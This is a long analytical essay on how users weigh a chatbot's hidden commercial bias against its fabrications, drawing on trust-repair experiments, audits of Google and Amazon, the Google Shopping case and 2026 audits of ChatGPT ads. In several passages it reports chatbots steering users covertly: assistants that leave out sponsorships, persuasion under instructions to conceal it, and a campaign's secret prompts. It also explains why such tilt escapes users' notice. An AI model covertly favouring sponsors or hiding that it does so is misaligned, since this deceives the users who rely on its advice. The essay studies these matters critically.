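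That is true only for a user who knows who the sponsors are. Imagine 100 equally good novels, 20 of them sponsored, and a reader who has no idea which. A neutral assistant recommends any given novel 1% of the time. A strongly tilted one recommends each sponsored novel 3.06% of the time and each of the others 0.485% of the time. For this reader, any novel has a 20% chance of being sponsored, so the probability that the tilted assistant would recommend it is

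0.20 × 3.06% + 0.80 × 0.485% = 1%

This probability is the same for the neutral assistant, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader's suspicion stays at 10%, whatever the degree of tilt. Repetition would offer a small clue, because a strongly tilted assistant would recommend the same novel in two separate answers about 2% of the time, compared with 1% for a neutral one. But an assistant with no commercial bias would also repeat itself if it favored certain novels.

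### What the user would need to know

Most of the information the user lacks is available to someone else. The provider could find out what an impartial version of the system would have recommended, but the user cannot, which is why impartial advice is a credence good. Even if the user saw both answers, a single difference between them would be weak evidence of bias, because chatbots often give different answers to the same question.

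The provider also knows which companies pay it. If the tilt were strong, a user with that list could get fairly strong evidence of it from seven answers that would otherwise be worthless as evidence. Advertisement labels reveal only the sponsors the provider chooses to label.

Other users' answers would help too. Someone who asks for one recommendation a week would need more than four years to collect 220 answers, but 220 users could collect them in a week. People with very different tastes might also notice that the chatbot had recommended the same novel to all of them. But chatbot conversations are usually private, so users rarely get to compare answers.

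Users could instead ask a second chatbot, but its agreement may mean very little. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) is a philosophical paper on how laypeople can choose between specialists who disagree. It uses Bayes' rule to show that a second opinion adds evidence only if the second adviser is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A guru's devoted followers fail this test, however many there are. A second chatbot that relied on the same promotional web pages as the first would also fail, because it would agree whether or not the product was good.

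### Whether the asymmetry is irrational

If the calculations are roughly right, a perfectly rational user would also lose trust after catching a fabrication and keep it after receiving covertly sponsored advice. On this view, people respond sensibly to the evidence they have, and we can explain their behavior without assuming that they care more about accuracy than loyalty. Some philosophers would defend the trusting user on principle. Goldman quotes Tyler Burge's view that people are entitled to accept what others tell them unless they have stronger reasons not to.

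People reason imperfectly. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues made little use of the false answers they had resisted, and the participants who predicted second dates seem to have overreacted to single outcomes. But better reasoning about the answers alone would not have helped the reader of the sponsored novel, because the likelihood ratio was 1.

The opposing view is that users have other evidence, because they often know something about the adviser. Goldman gives the example of someone in a parked car with closed eyes while a stranger describes the passing traffic. It seems reasonable to believe the stranger. If the listener then looks and sees that the stranger is wearing a blindfold, believing them is no longer reasonable, even though the listener has not caught any errors. Knowing that an adviser earns money from sponsors is also evidence, but it is weaker, because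 a sponsored adviser can still give good advice.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence about experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their track records, and their interests and biases. He thinks interests are often among the easiest to find out about. He cites a comparison of cancer drug studies in which 38% of those funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavorable conclusions, but only 5% of those funded by drug companies did. A reader could not have found this pattern in any single study. Companies may have funded more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap, but a reader who knew only who funded a study would still have reason for caution.

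Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check claims that only experts can judge today. Only a specialist can say now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see for themselves. Users can check a chatbot's references in this way, but they may never be able to check whether its recommendations are impartial. Someone who judges a chatbot by its track record is therefore judging only its accuracy, and has to examine the interests behind it for evidence of its impartiality.

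*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that conflicting interests are a greater danger in human communication than incompetence. Other people are mistaken about as often as we are and know things we don't, so we would usually benefit from trusting their competence, even blindly. But their interests rarely match ours exactly, and they sometimes benefit from misleading us. For example, we might generally trust a friend's opinion of Japanese prints, but trust it less when she is selling one.

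Sperber and colleagues say that people can be vigilant without being distrustful. They compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where people trust one another not to collide partly because everyone is watching where they are going. A user could likewise take a chatbot's help with grammar at face value and become more careful when the conversation turns to something for sale.

They also point out that speakers can damage their reputations by misleading people they deal with repeatedly, which gives them a reason to be honest. That reason weakens when listeners can't find out they were misled. Users without feedback therefore need to be more cautious than users with it, but in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the adviser that was always wrong had more influence on people who received no feedback than on people who did.

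Checking facts is also a poor defence against an adviser who misleads without lying. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a researcher with drug-company funding who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. Listeners have to consider the researcher's agenda before they think to ask about the other patients. Wu and colleagues tested chatbots as flight-booking assistants and found that they often misled users in the same way, by not mentioning the sponsorship.

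Whether people actually discount advice in this way is less clear. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of how AI models weigh advice, cites evidence that people find scientific research less credible once they learn it was privately funded, and that a Bayesian model best describes how people judge advisers. *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025) develops such a model to explain how people weigh an adviser's incentives and intentions together.

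Thaler (2021), in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, found that incentives made senders of political messages less truthful but had no measurable effect on how truthful recipients considered them or on what recipients believed. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, casts doubt on whether laypeople can reliably settle disputes between experts by assessing the experts.

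Both views are compatible with Bayes' rule and differ mainly in their starting point. Suppose that learning about a chatbot's advertising business raises a user's suspicion of bias from 10% to 50%. If the user doesn't know who the sponsors are, any single answer is as likely from a biased chatbot as from an unbiased one (a likelihood ratio of 1), so the suspicion stays at 50%. Another user who starts at 10% stays at 10%. The two could use the same chatbot for years without their estimates moving closer to each other or to the truth.

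It is therefore hard to call users irrational for continuing to trust a chatbot that seems to have no reason to favor anyone. Users who know that the provider sells advertising have less justification for fully trusting its shopping advice from the start. Nobody has established how much less they should trust it, which would depend on how often providers in the same position bias their answers.

Readers who rightly trust a chatbot less may still have reason to follow its advice. In the earlier example, the best novel was worth 10 to a reader and the sponsored one 8. Suppose the reader would choose a novel worth 7 without help. A strongly biased chatbot that names a sponsored novel 61.2% of the time and the best one otherwise gives advice worth 0.612 × 8 + 0.388 × 10, or about 8.8 on average. Since that is more than 7, the reader should follow the advice, even while certain that it is biased.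 By the same reasoning, someone who would otherwise not have borrowed should ignore a chatbot that promotes payday loans.

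## How people judge a discovered bias compared with a discovered mistake

Users may keep trusting a biased chatbot only because they don't know about the bias. If they learned that it favored a sponsor, they might lose far more trust than they would over a mistake, so a few such discoveries could reduce trust as much as many fabrications. In the earlier formula for the expected loss of trust, this objection concerns the blame rate and the size of the drop.

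Researchers call a breach of trust an ability violation if people blame it on a lack of skill or knowledge, and an integrity violation if they blame it on dishonesty or divided loyalty. People usually see a fabricated reference as an ability violation and a hidden sponsor as an integrity violation.

### Why one dishonest act counts for so much

In 1979 the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer proposed a theory of how people infer someone's character from a single act. *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect* (2017) illustrates it with basketball. Only a skilled player can slam-dunk, so one dunk is convincing evidence of ability. A miss shows much less, because even Michael Jordan missed occasionally. Judgments of honesty work the other way, because observers assume that honest people don't lie but that dishonest people tell the truth whenever it suits them. One lie is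 therefore enough to mark someone as dishonest, while one honest act is weak evidence of honesty.

Bayes' rule gives the same result if those assumptions are right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest adviser misleads clients in 0.1% of cases and a dishonest one in 10%. One deception multiplies the odds that the adviser is dishonest by 100, and it takes about 44 honest answers to return the odds to where they were. Suppose also that a skilled player makes a hard shot 80% of the time and an unskilled one 1% of the time. One success multiplies the odds that the player is skilled by 80, while a miss divides them by only about 5.

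In the 2017 study, participants judged people in 32 short scenarios and reacted more strongly to moral behaviour than to displays of ability. According to the paper, an unkind act is obvious at once, while the victim of a dishonest one may find out late or never.

The theory is about how people judge other people, and it may not fit chatbots as well. Observers excuse a person's failure because the person may have been tired or not trying, but those excuses don't apply to a chatbot. In the experiments described earlier, participants doubted that a statistical model could learn from its mistakes, and they took an aid's failure at an easy task as a sign that it would fail at harder ones. One fabricated reference may therefore count against a chatbot more than one blunder counts against a person, which would narrow the gap between how harshly people judge a mistake and how harshly they judge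 a discovered bias.

### Accusations of incompetence and dishonesty

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, compared the two kinds of violation directly. Participants played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a recorded job interview. The recruiter mentioned a report that the applicant had filed a tax return understating a client's capital gains. The faulty return was the same in both versions of the interview, but in one she had supposedly not known the tax rules well enough, and in the other she had done it on purpose.

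In a pilot study, 71 students rated the applicant just before the accusation and again just after it, before she had replied. The table shows how far their average ratings fell on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Fall after accusation of incompetence | Fall after accusation of dishonesty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her competence | 2.96 | 1.89 | 0.6 |
| Her integrity | 1.81 | 2.97 | 1.6 |
| Willingness to hire her | 2.02 | 2.84 | 1.4 |
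| Responsibility they would give her | 1.52 | 1.81 | 1.2 |
| Willingness to take a risk on her | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.0 |

Dishonesty harmed the applicant more, but not overwhelmingly. It reduced willingness to hire her by 40% more than incompetence did, but made no difference to how far participants would put themselves at risk. Both accusations were unproven, and participants may have discounted them.

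In the main experiment, with 200 students, the applicant either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics. When she was accused of incompetence, willingness to hire her was slightly higher after an apology (4.56) than after a denial (4.22). When she was accused of dishonesty, it was higher after a denial (4.45) than after an apology (3.57). Kim and colleagues explain this with Reeder and Brewer's theory. An apology admits guilt and promises improvement. The promise helps when the fault is incompetence, because people believe that someone can learn the tax rules, but they treat an admission of dishonesty as conclusive evidence of character. Fuoli et al. note that later experiments on people have also found that denial can work better than an apology when someone is accused of abusing trust for personal gain.

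A second experiment, with 444 students, added an official ruling that the applicant was guilty or innocent. When she was found guilty, the type of fault hardly affected participants' willingness to hire her. It was 4.21 for incompetence and 4.07 for dishonesty if she had apologised, and 2.85 and 2.82 if she had denied the accusation. Yet after an apology, participants still rated the dishonest applicant's integrity much lower than the incompetent applicant's (2.63 compared with 4.60). The ruling may have obscured the difference between the two faults because it used the word "malfeasance" for both.

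When the applicant denied her incompetence and the ruling then confirmed it, her integrity rating was 2.62, almost the same as for an applicant who had cheated on the tax return on purpose. A chatbot that insists a fake reference is genuine might similarly turn an ability violation into an integrity violation.

These results give a company a reason to deny a hidden commercial bias. Denial is risky when the facts may come out, but individual users can rarely prove that a sponsor influenced an answer.

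### When a machine chooses to put someone at risk

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, tested whether people judge a machine's motives as they judge an applicant's. In the study, 44 students, most of them Dutch, played two missions in a virtual war zone, following a partner that could detect explosives. The partner was a robot for half of the students and a human soldier for the other half. During each mission, an explosive went off harmlessly just ahead of the student.

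The partner later explained what had happened. In one mission, it said its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route, despite the danger, because they were losing time. Students rated the partner's ability, benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and integrity (whether it was honest and kept to acceptable principles) on a five-point scale.

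| Explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The explosion lowered students' ratings by about the same amount in both missions, since they did not yet know the reason for it. Once they learned the reason, benevolence and integrity ratings returned almost to their starting levels if it was an error, but if it was a deliberate choice, integrity stayed low and benevolence fell further. The average of the three ratings ended about 0.4 points below its starting level after an error and 1.2 points below after a choice. This roughly threefold difference was much larger than the difference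 in the pilot study with the job applicant.

The difference might be larger or smaller for a chatbot than it was in the experiment. The partner admitted failure when explaining the error but defended itself when explaining the choice, so the admission may account for some of the recovery. But the partner had chosen speed for the sake of a shared mission. A sponsored chatbot serves someone else, and people might judge that more harshly.

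Students reacted to the robot and the soldier in much the same way, although with only 22 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. They liked the partner less after the choice, but the two explanations did not reliably change whether they would take the partner on another mission, so reliance may fall less than liking does.

The reason behind a choice also affects trust. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot that at one point refused to come and help. Trust fell from about 8 out of 10 to between 4 and 5. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 6.2 when the robot had said only that it was busy, and to 7.9 when the robot had said that it needed to help someone leave the building first.

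Most people would accept a refusal meant to save a life, but not one meant to save time at their risk. A chatbot that said it recommended something because a publisher had paid for the recommendation would be telling the truth, but would give the reader no reason to trust its next one.

### What apologies and corrections can repair

Trust repair is anything a person or system says or does to restore trust after a breach. Most research on repair by machines has dealt with plain mistakes. Esterwood (2023), in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, summarises a series of experiments in a virtual warehouse, where a participant and a robot processed boxes together and the robot sometimes picked the wrong one. The robot then apologised, denied responsibility, explained the error or promised to do better.

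After three errors, none of these responses had fully restored the robot's perceived ability or integrity, and denial was the least effective. The University of Michigan's *Robot* (2023), a news release on this study by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, reports 240 participants. Perceived integrity suffered even though the robot had only picked up the wrong boxes, possibly because a robot that repeatedly promises to do better and fails starts to look insincere. In a related experiment, repairs had a measurable effect on trust only after the second error, so their effect seems to depend on the number of earlier errors as well as the wording.

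Demonstrated improvement restores trust better than words do. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a study of chatbots that correct themselves, cites earlier research in which a system that had visibly improved ended up more trusted than it was at the start. It also cites evidence that when a failure of ability damages trust, the best response is to show that one can find and fix the problem.

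After a chatbot fabricates a reference, it can supply a real one that the student can look up. It can't repair a hidden bias in the same way. If the provider promises that sponsors no longer influence its book recommendations, the next recommendation will look the same to the reader whether or not the promise is true. The reader has to take the provider's word for it, just after learning that the provider kept quiet about its sponsors. A discovered bias could therefore reduce trust more in the long run than a discovered mistake, even if both upset people equally at first.

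### Fabrication, factual error and bias compared

The closest comparison for chatbots comes from Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*. They showed 162 people three conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user named Alice:

- **Fabrication:** Alice asked for research on mindfulness, and the chatbot cited a paper that did not exist.
- **Factual error:** it gave the wrong time for her reservation, apparently because it had confused time zones.
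- **Bias:** Alice said she liked solving problems and working in teams, and it suggested nursing or teaching. She asked whether it would have said the same to a boy.

In each case Alice pointed out the fault, and the chatbot apologised and gave a better answer. Participants then rated how angry they would be and whether they would stop using the chatbot. These ratings, combined on a seven-point scale, averaged 3.69 for fabrication, 3.43 for factual error and 3.27 for bias, but the differences could be due to chance. Participants were less inclined to trust the chatbot's next answer after a fabrication or a biased suggestion than after a factual error, while fabrication and bias did not differ reliably.

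Participants disagreed about how serious the bias was, which suggests that people don't always judge a discovered bias much more harshly than a discovered mistake. In their written comments, 40% called the bias a minor error and 19% a major one. One thought Alice was being too sensitive, while another saw blatant sexism that would make them much less likely to use the chatbot. Because reactions vary this much, an average can hide a minority who lose most of their trust.

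Comments on the fabrication were more practical. About 20% of participants said their trust would depend on how the chatbot performed in future, and 15% expected to change how they used it. One said they would not have been angry about a single mistake but would probably not have used the chatbot again, since it might make another. Similarly, only 9% of the everyday users surveyed by Ryser and colleagues expressed an emotional reaction to hallucinations.

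Participants also preferred an apology that explained what had gone wrong when the AI made a factual error. For bias, they preferred one that acknowledged the harm, because blaming the training data sounded to some of them like an excuse. They had no clear preference about how the AI should apologize for fabrication.

Alice identified every fault, so the experiment compared a visible mistake with a visible bias, which a fair test of the kind of fault requires. Ashktorab and colleagues deliberately chose faults that a user could plausibly detect and left out subtler ones such as flattery. But the chatbot's recommendation of nursing reflected a gender stereotype, not a paid promotion. The study also measured future trust by asking whether the next answer would be correct. Someone who discovered a hidden sponsor might still expect correct facts but no longer expect impartial advice, and this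 question would not capture that change.

### Whether people blame the model or its maker

A chatbot can commit an integrity violation only if it is capable of having integrity. Participants in the same study rated chatbots' control over and responsibility for their own actions at only 2.5 out of 7. When asked to explain, 39% described chatbots as programmed code that cannot act by itself, 31% held the people who create or use them responsible, and 30% said that a machine without consciousness cannot be responsible.

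This may be why machines provoke less anger when they treat people unfairly. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022), by Yochanan Bigman and colleagues, reports eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, mainly because they did not think the algorithm was prejudiced. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible when an algorithm was at fault.

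*Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context* reports a similar pattern in teamwork. Ability violations worsened people's mood more when they came from a robot, and integrity violations did so more when they came from a human. If chatbots are like these robots, people will resent a chatbot's mistakes more than a human adviser's and its disloyalty less, contrary to the objection that discovered bias reduces trust more. However, Kox and colleagues found no difference between the robot and the soldier.

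Commercial bias may provoke more blame than a stereotype because its motive is obvious. Training data can give a model a stereotype without anyone intending it, but someone has to choose to sell a sponsorship. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a campaign's secret instructions to its chatbot, the participants turned against the campaign's methods as well as the chatbot.

If users blame the company, a better model may not regain their trust, and they may start to doubt the company's other products. Even a widely noticed bias reduces trust only slightly if users blame neither the company nor the model. We do not know which of these reactions is more common for sponsored chatbots.

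### Guests who discovered inflated hotel ratings

The best real-world evidence comes from hotel ratings. In a 2017 paper on rating platforms, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues compared the scores of 803 hotels on three websites. On one site, the scores for poor and middling hotels were up to 37% higher than on the others. Whatever the cause, inflated ratings are useful to a business that sells hotel rooms.

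The researchers found 162 guests who had discovered the bias on their own and written about it in their reviews. These guests had just rated the hotel themselves, so they knew what the overall score should be and could see that the site displayed a higher one. Users of a sponsored chatbot don't have an unbiased result to compare with the biased one.

Many of them then used their reviews to warn others about the site instead of describing the hotel. Some tried to work out how the site calculated its scores, some tried to correct the inflated figure, and some wrote that they no longer trusted the site. Discovered bias can damage trust, and people who discover it may also tell others, so a single user's loss of trust does not capture the full effect.

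But Eslami and colleagues could study only guests who had noticed the bias and cared enough to mention it. Others may have noticed it and not minded, or left the site without mentioning it. The study also had no comparison group of guests who had found an innocent mistake on the site, such as a wrong address.

No published experiment seems to have compared people who discover a chatbot's fabrication with people who discover its hidden sponsor. Salvi and colleagues and Tang and colleagues recorded how people reacted once they knew a chatbot had steered them, but neither study compared this with reactions to an error. A good test would follow Kox and colleagues in keeping the harm constant. Everyone would receive the same bad recommendation, learn with equal certainty that the cause was either an error or a sponsor, and later choose whether to follow the chatbot's advice again.

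### What people predict and what OpenAI reported

Without such an experiment, public debate has relied on surveys and company statements, which appear to conflict. In Ipsos' *AI skepticism is still high, and ads could hurt trust even more*, 63% of American adults said that ads would make them trust AI search results less, and only 36% thought ads would make shopping simpler. Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows* splits the 63% into 27% who agreed strongly and 36% who agreed somewhat, while 24% disagreed. The survey sampled 1,085 people, and EMARKETER's *Ads in AI Search Results Would Undermine Trust for a Majority* (2026) dates it to 27 and 28 January 2026, with a margin of error of ±3.6 percentage points.

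About six weeks into its test of ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few users dismissed the ads (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 26 March 2026 update). By August it had extended the ads to several more countries, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Brazil.

The survey is good evidence that most Americans disliked the idea of advertisements in ChatGPT, but they were predicting their reactions before the test had begun, and people often misjudge how they will react to something. Respondents who agreed that trust would fall also didn't say by how much, so someone who expected a tiny drop would have given the same answer as someone who expected to give up on ChatGPT.

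OpenAI could observe actual users, which is an advantage over asking people to imagine how they would react. But it did not say what its trust metrics were, how large a change they could have detected or how many people they covered. If the metrics were based on usage or satisfaction, they could have missed a loss of trust, since neither tracks trust reliably. The company also has a commercial interest in reporting good news about its advertisements. Users who objected to the advertisements could avoid them by paying for a plan without them or accepting fewer free messages, so those who minded most may not have been among the people OpenAI measured.

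Both findings could be accurate. People may have expected to mind the ads, then found that a labelled box below the answer bothered them little. Ipsos introduced its results by describing paid placement in ChatGPT's responses, which sounds more intrusive than what OpenAI launched. Some respondents may have been picturing that kind of placement, although the question itself may have been worded differently.

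Neither finding establishes how people respond to discovered bias. Users who saw a labelled advertisement and believed OpenAI's promise of independent answers had not discovered any bias, so they had no particular reason to trust the answers less. A leaked document showing that advertisers did influence the answers would be a very different test.

### How much worse a discovered bias would have to be

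Even without a direct comparison, it is possible to calculate how much more a discovered bias would have to cost for bias to do as much total damage as fabrication. Let R be the average trust lost when a user notices a bias, divided by the average trust lost when a user notices a fabrication. R combines how often people blame the system and how far their trust drops when they do. The total losses are equal when

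R = (frequency of fabrication × share who notice it) / (frequency of bias × share who notice it)

In the book experiment, 14.6% of participants reported bias when the chatbot had instructions to conceal its persuasion. Assume that half of users notice a fabrication. This 50% is an assumption, not a measurement, since the true figure depends on how often people check. If the two faults are equally frequent, the break-even value is

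R = 0.50 / 0.146 = 3.4

A discovered bias would therefore have to reduce trust about 3.4 times as much as a discovered fabrication. The next table varies the assumption and also uses 22.3%, the share of participants who reported bias when the chatbot persuaded them openly.

| Share who notice a fabrication (assumed) | Break-even R, concealed persuasion | Break-even R, open persuasion |
|---|---|---|
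| 20% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 5.5 | 3.6 |

The break-even values are probably too low, because the researchers asked participants directly about bias and some of those who reported it were guessing. Fewer people would notice the bias in everyday use.

The experiments suggest a wide range for R. Ashktorab and colleagues found no reliable difference between bias and fabrication, which would put R near 1. Willingness to hire the job applicant fell 1.4 times as far after an accusation of dishonesty. In the study by Kox and colleagues, the lasting loss of trust was about 3.3 times as large after a choice. None of these experiments involved a sponsored chatbot, and ratios of questionnaire scores are only a rough guide. But most of the range lies below 3.4. If the faults were equally common and half of users noticed fabrications, fabrication would therefore probably reduce trust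 in a chatbot more than concealed bias would, even if people considered bias somewhat worse.

Bias could, however, be more common than fabrication, because a company that sold influence over its chatbot's answers might use it in every conversation about shopping. Suppose that 5% of answers contain a fabrication and a third favor a sponsor. With the same noticing rates as before, the break-even value drops to about 0.5, and bias erodes more trust overall even if each discovery of it does only slightly more than half the damage of discovering a fabrication. If only 2% of users noticed the bias, the value would rise to 3.75, so a company that steered people this often would be protected only if almost nobody noticed.

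The noticing rate could also rise suddenly. If every user read a newspaper report about the steering, the rate would go from 14.6% to 100% and, with equal frequencies, the break-even value would fall from 3.4 to 0.5.

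## How audits find bias that users miss

A newspaper can report hidden steering only if someone has evidence of it. Occasionally that evidence is a company's own admission. In the early 1980s, American Airlines owned SABRE, a computer system that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines, and SABRE listed American's flights ahead of its rivals'. Robert Crandall, the airline's president, told Congress that this preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system. US regulators restricted the practice in 1984.

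*Auditing Algorithms* (2014), a paper by Christian Sandvig and colleagues on how to investigate online platforms, tells this story. Few companies are as frank as Crandall was, so outsiders usually have to run an audit, querying a system methodically to find patterns that single answers do not show. Audits have measured how much space Google gives its own services and how high Amazon ranks its own brands. It has been harder to prove that money is the reason for these patterns, and two large chatbot audits from 2026 did not test whether payment changes the answers.

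### What each audit design compares

Sandvig and colleagues adapted the method from research on discrimination. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés and randomly gave them names that sounded either white or Black. The résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks. An applicant who never hears back cannot tell why, but the researchers could detect the bias because they had sent thousands of applications and varied only the name.

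Four designs are common in audits of online systems.

| Design | What the auditor compares | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated queries | Many answers to the same or similar questions | How often a system shows something, and how much its answers vary |
| Matched pairs | Two queries or accounts that differ in one respect | Whether that difference changes the answer |
| Simulated accounts | Invented users with different profiles or histories | How treatment varies between kinds of user, if the simulation is realistic |
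| Donated user data | Results that real users received and agreed to share | What people actually see, but usually not why |

Outsiders can rarely obtain a company's code, and Sandvig and colleagues doubt that reading it would reveal much without the data the system runs on.

A matched pair can differ by a single character. In 2010 the economist Benjamin Edelman, who had worked as a consultant for competitors of Google, searched Google for "acne" and found a link to Google's own health service at the top. When he added a comma, the link no longer appeared there. A comma does not change which page is most useful to someone with acne, so Google was apparently giving its own service special treatment for certain exact phrases.

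Two identical searches can return different results by chance, so auditors comparing a matched pair of searches usually run a third that is identical to one of them. They count only the difference within the pair that exceeds the difference between the two identical searches. Anikó Hannák and colleagues used this approach in 2013 to compare the results of 200 real Google users with those of fresh accounts. They found that personalisation, the tailoring of results to the user, accounted for differences in 11.7% of the results.

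Simulated accounts, which researchers call sock puppets, let an auditor study users who would be hard to recruit. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, gave accounts different names and dates of birth and used cheap and expensive devices to stand in for low and high incomes. The method's weakness is that most simulated users follow a script, unlike real people.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, tried to make simulated users behave more naturally. They put language models in charge of 1,120 accounts on the social network X for 24 days after the 2024 American election. Each model had one of 14 personalities, based on census and polling data, and decided for itself which posts to like and which authors to follow. Accounts with the same personality differed only in the age,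 gender or location that X could see. The effect of such a signal is

E(Y | s₁, behaviour) − E(Y | s₀, behaviour)

where Y is an outcome such as the share of political posts in the feed, s₁ and s₀ are two values of the signal (say, ages 55 and 25), and the rule for choosing actions is the same in both terms. Comparing real people aged 55 and 25 would mix the effect of their age with the effect of everything they do differently.

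The signals had almost no effect when averaged over all the personalities. They did have effects for particular personalities, in varying directions, and about twice as many of these were statistically significant as chance alone would produce. Roughly half of the significant effects may therefore be flukes, and the audit does not show which ones. An auditor who tests enough combinations will always find some apparent bias, and so should decide beforehand which combinations matter.

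### Whether a company's own products rank first on merit

The Markup, a nonprofit news outlet, ran two large audits based on repeated queries. In 2020, its reporters Adrianne Jeffries and Leon Yin searched Google for more than 15,000 popular queries and measured how much of the first results page on a phone Google gave to its own content. Google's services and the answers it displayed directly took up 41% of the page and 63% of the part visible without scrolling. Google objected that the queries were not representative.

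A more basic problem is that Google's 41% share of the page is not evidence of bias by itself. Someone who wants tomorrow's weather may prefer a forecast at the top of the page to ten links. To call that share excessive, an auditor has to estimate the counterfactual ranking, which is how the page would look if Google had no stake in the outcome.

In a 2021 audit of Amazon that tried to account for quality, Yin and Jeffries ran 3,492 popular product searches. Amazon's own brands and products sold only on Amazon made up about 6% of the products but held first place about a fifth of the time. Membership in this group alone correctly predicted whether a product came first in about seven out of ten cases, making it a better predictor than customer ratings or the number of reviews. Amazon denied favoring its own brands in search results.

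Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay (2023) studied the same question with data from volunteers, who installed a browser extension that recorded what Amazon showed them while they shopped. Amazon's brands ranked higher than products with similar recorded characteristics. This advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the one other companies got by paying Amazon for sponsored positions.

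Amazon can still reply that its products are better in ways the researchers couldn't see. The company knows how often customers return a kettle and whether they buy the brand again. In the simplest case, what an audit like this measures is

measured advantage = bonus for the company's own brand + difference in hidden quality

Suppose an Amazon kettle ranks as high as a competitor's kettle whose customer rating is half a star better. If a low return rate accounts for 0.3 stars of that advantage, the bonus for being Amazon's own product is only 0.2 stars. If Amazon's kettles are returned more often than others, the bonus is more than half a star. More searches would measure the total advantage more precisely, but they would not separate the bonus from the effect of return rates.

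An audit can test a ranking for bias by comparing it with one from a company with different interests. Edelman and Benjamin Lockwood compared leading search engines in 2011 and found that Google linked to Google's services more than three times as often as the other engines did. The other engines may have had their own reasons to rank Google's services low, so their rankings were an imperfect baseline. Edelman and Lockwood also found that, for some searches, a lower-ranked link to another site got more clicks than Google's own link at the top. A high position normally attracts clicks, as the experiments with rearranged results found, so a top link that gets fewer clicks than a lower one probably wasn't the most useful result.

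A stronger method is to test both versions on users. Michael Luca, Tim Wu and colleagues (2015) did this in *Does Google Content Degrade Google Search?* When people search for something like a local coffee shop, Google shows a prominent box with a map and several businesses. At the time, the box contained only Google's own listings and reviews. Participants saw either that box or one with results from across the web, which the researchers selected using Google's ordinary ranking. They were about 40% more likely to engage with the box that had results from across the web.

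This counterfactual is persuasive because it comes from Google's own ranking system. If Google had applied its usual standard of relevance to the box, users would apparently have found it more useful. The result still calls for caution, because several of the researchers worked for Yelp, a review site that competes with Google and had complained about it to regulators, and because clicks measure usefulness only roughly. The researchers also found that people engaged more when the box displayed more reviews, which suggests that Google's smaller stock of reviews was part of the problem.

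Even with a perfect counterfactual ranking, an auditor could not determine a company's motive. Google might have honestly overrated its own reviews. But worse results harm users whatever the motive, and an experiment can measure how much.

### The Google Shopping case

Regulators have disagreed about the same question. In January 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission closed an investigation of Google after concluding that the company could plausibly justify its prominent display of its own content as an improvement for users. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, reached a different conclusion about Google's price comparison service, now called Google Shopping, and fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017.

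The Commission had evidence that no user could have collected, including results from about 1.7 billion searches. Google placed its own comparison service at or near the top of the page and exempted it from the ranking rules that could demote rival services. On average, even the highest-ranked rival appeared only on the fourth page of results. The Commission also found that moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half.

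The Commission showed that Google, which dominated web search, had used one set of rules for its competitors and another for itself, and that traffic had shifted as a result. The exemption made this easier to prove than a dispute over quality, because the Commission did not have to show that rival services were better than Google's.

Google lost its first appeal in November 2021 and its final appeal in September 2024, when the EU's Court of Justice upheld the finding and the fine. The court added that whether a dominant company breaks the law by favoring its own products depends on the circumstances. Competitors have since sued for compensation. In November 2025 a Berlin court ordered Google to pay about €465 million to Idealo, a German price comparison site, and about €107 million to another company. Google said it would appeal.

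A newer law, the Digital Markets Act, bans designated "gatekeeper" companies from ranking their own services more favorably than similar services from others. In March 2025 the Commission announced its preliminary view that Google Search was breaking this rule.

A search engine can treat companies equally and still show users biased results. After the 2017 decision, Google let rival comparison services bid against its own for places in the shopping box. Google Shopping has to bid on the same terms as its rivals, but payment still affects what users see.

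### Chatbot audits in 2026

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* on August 5, 2026. They created 91 simulated accounts representing users from neighbourhoods that differed in income and racial composition. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the accounts held more than 127,000 conversations based on 335 prompts and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. Retailers and information companies placed about 57% of the ads.

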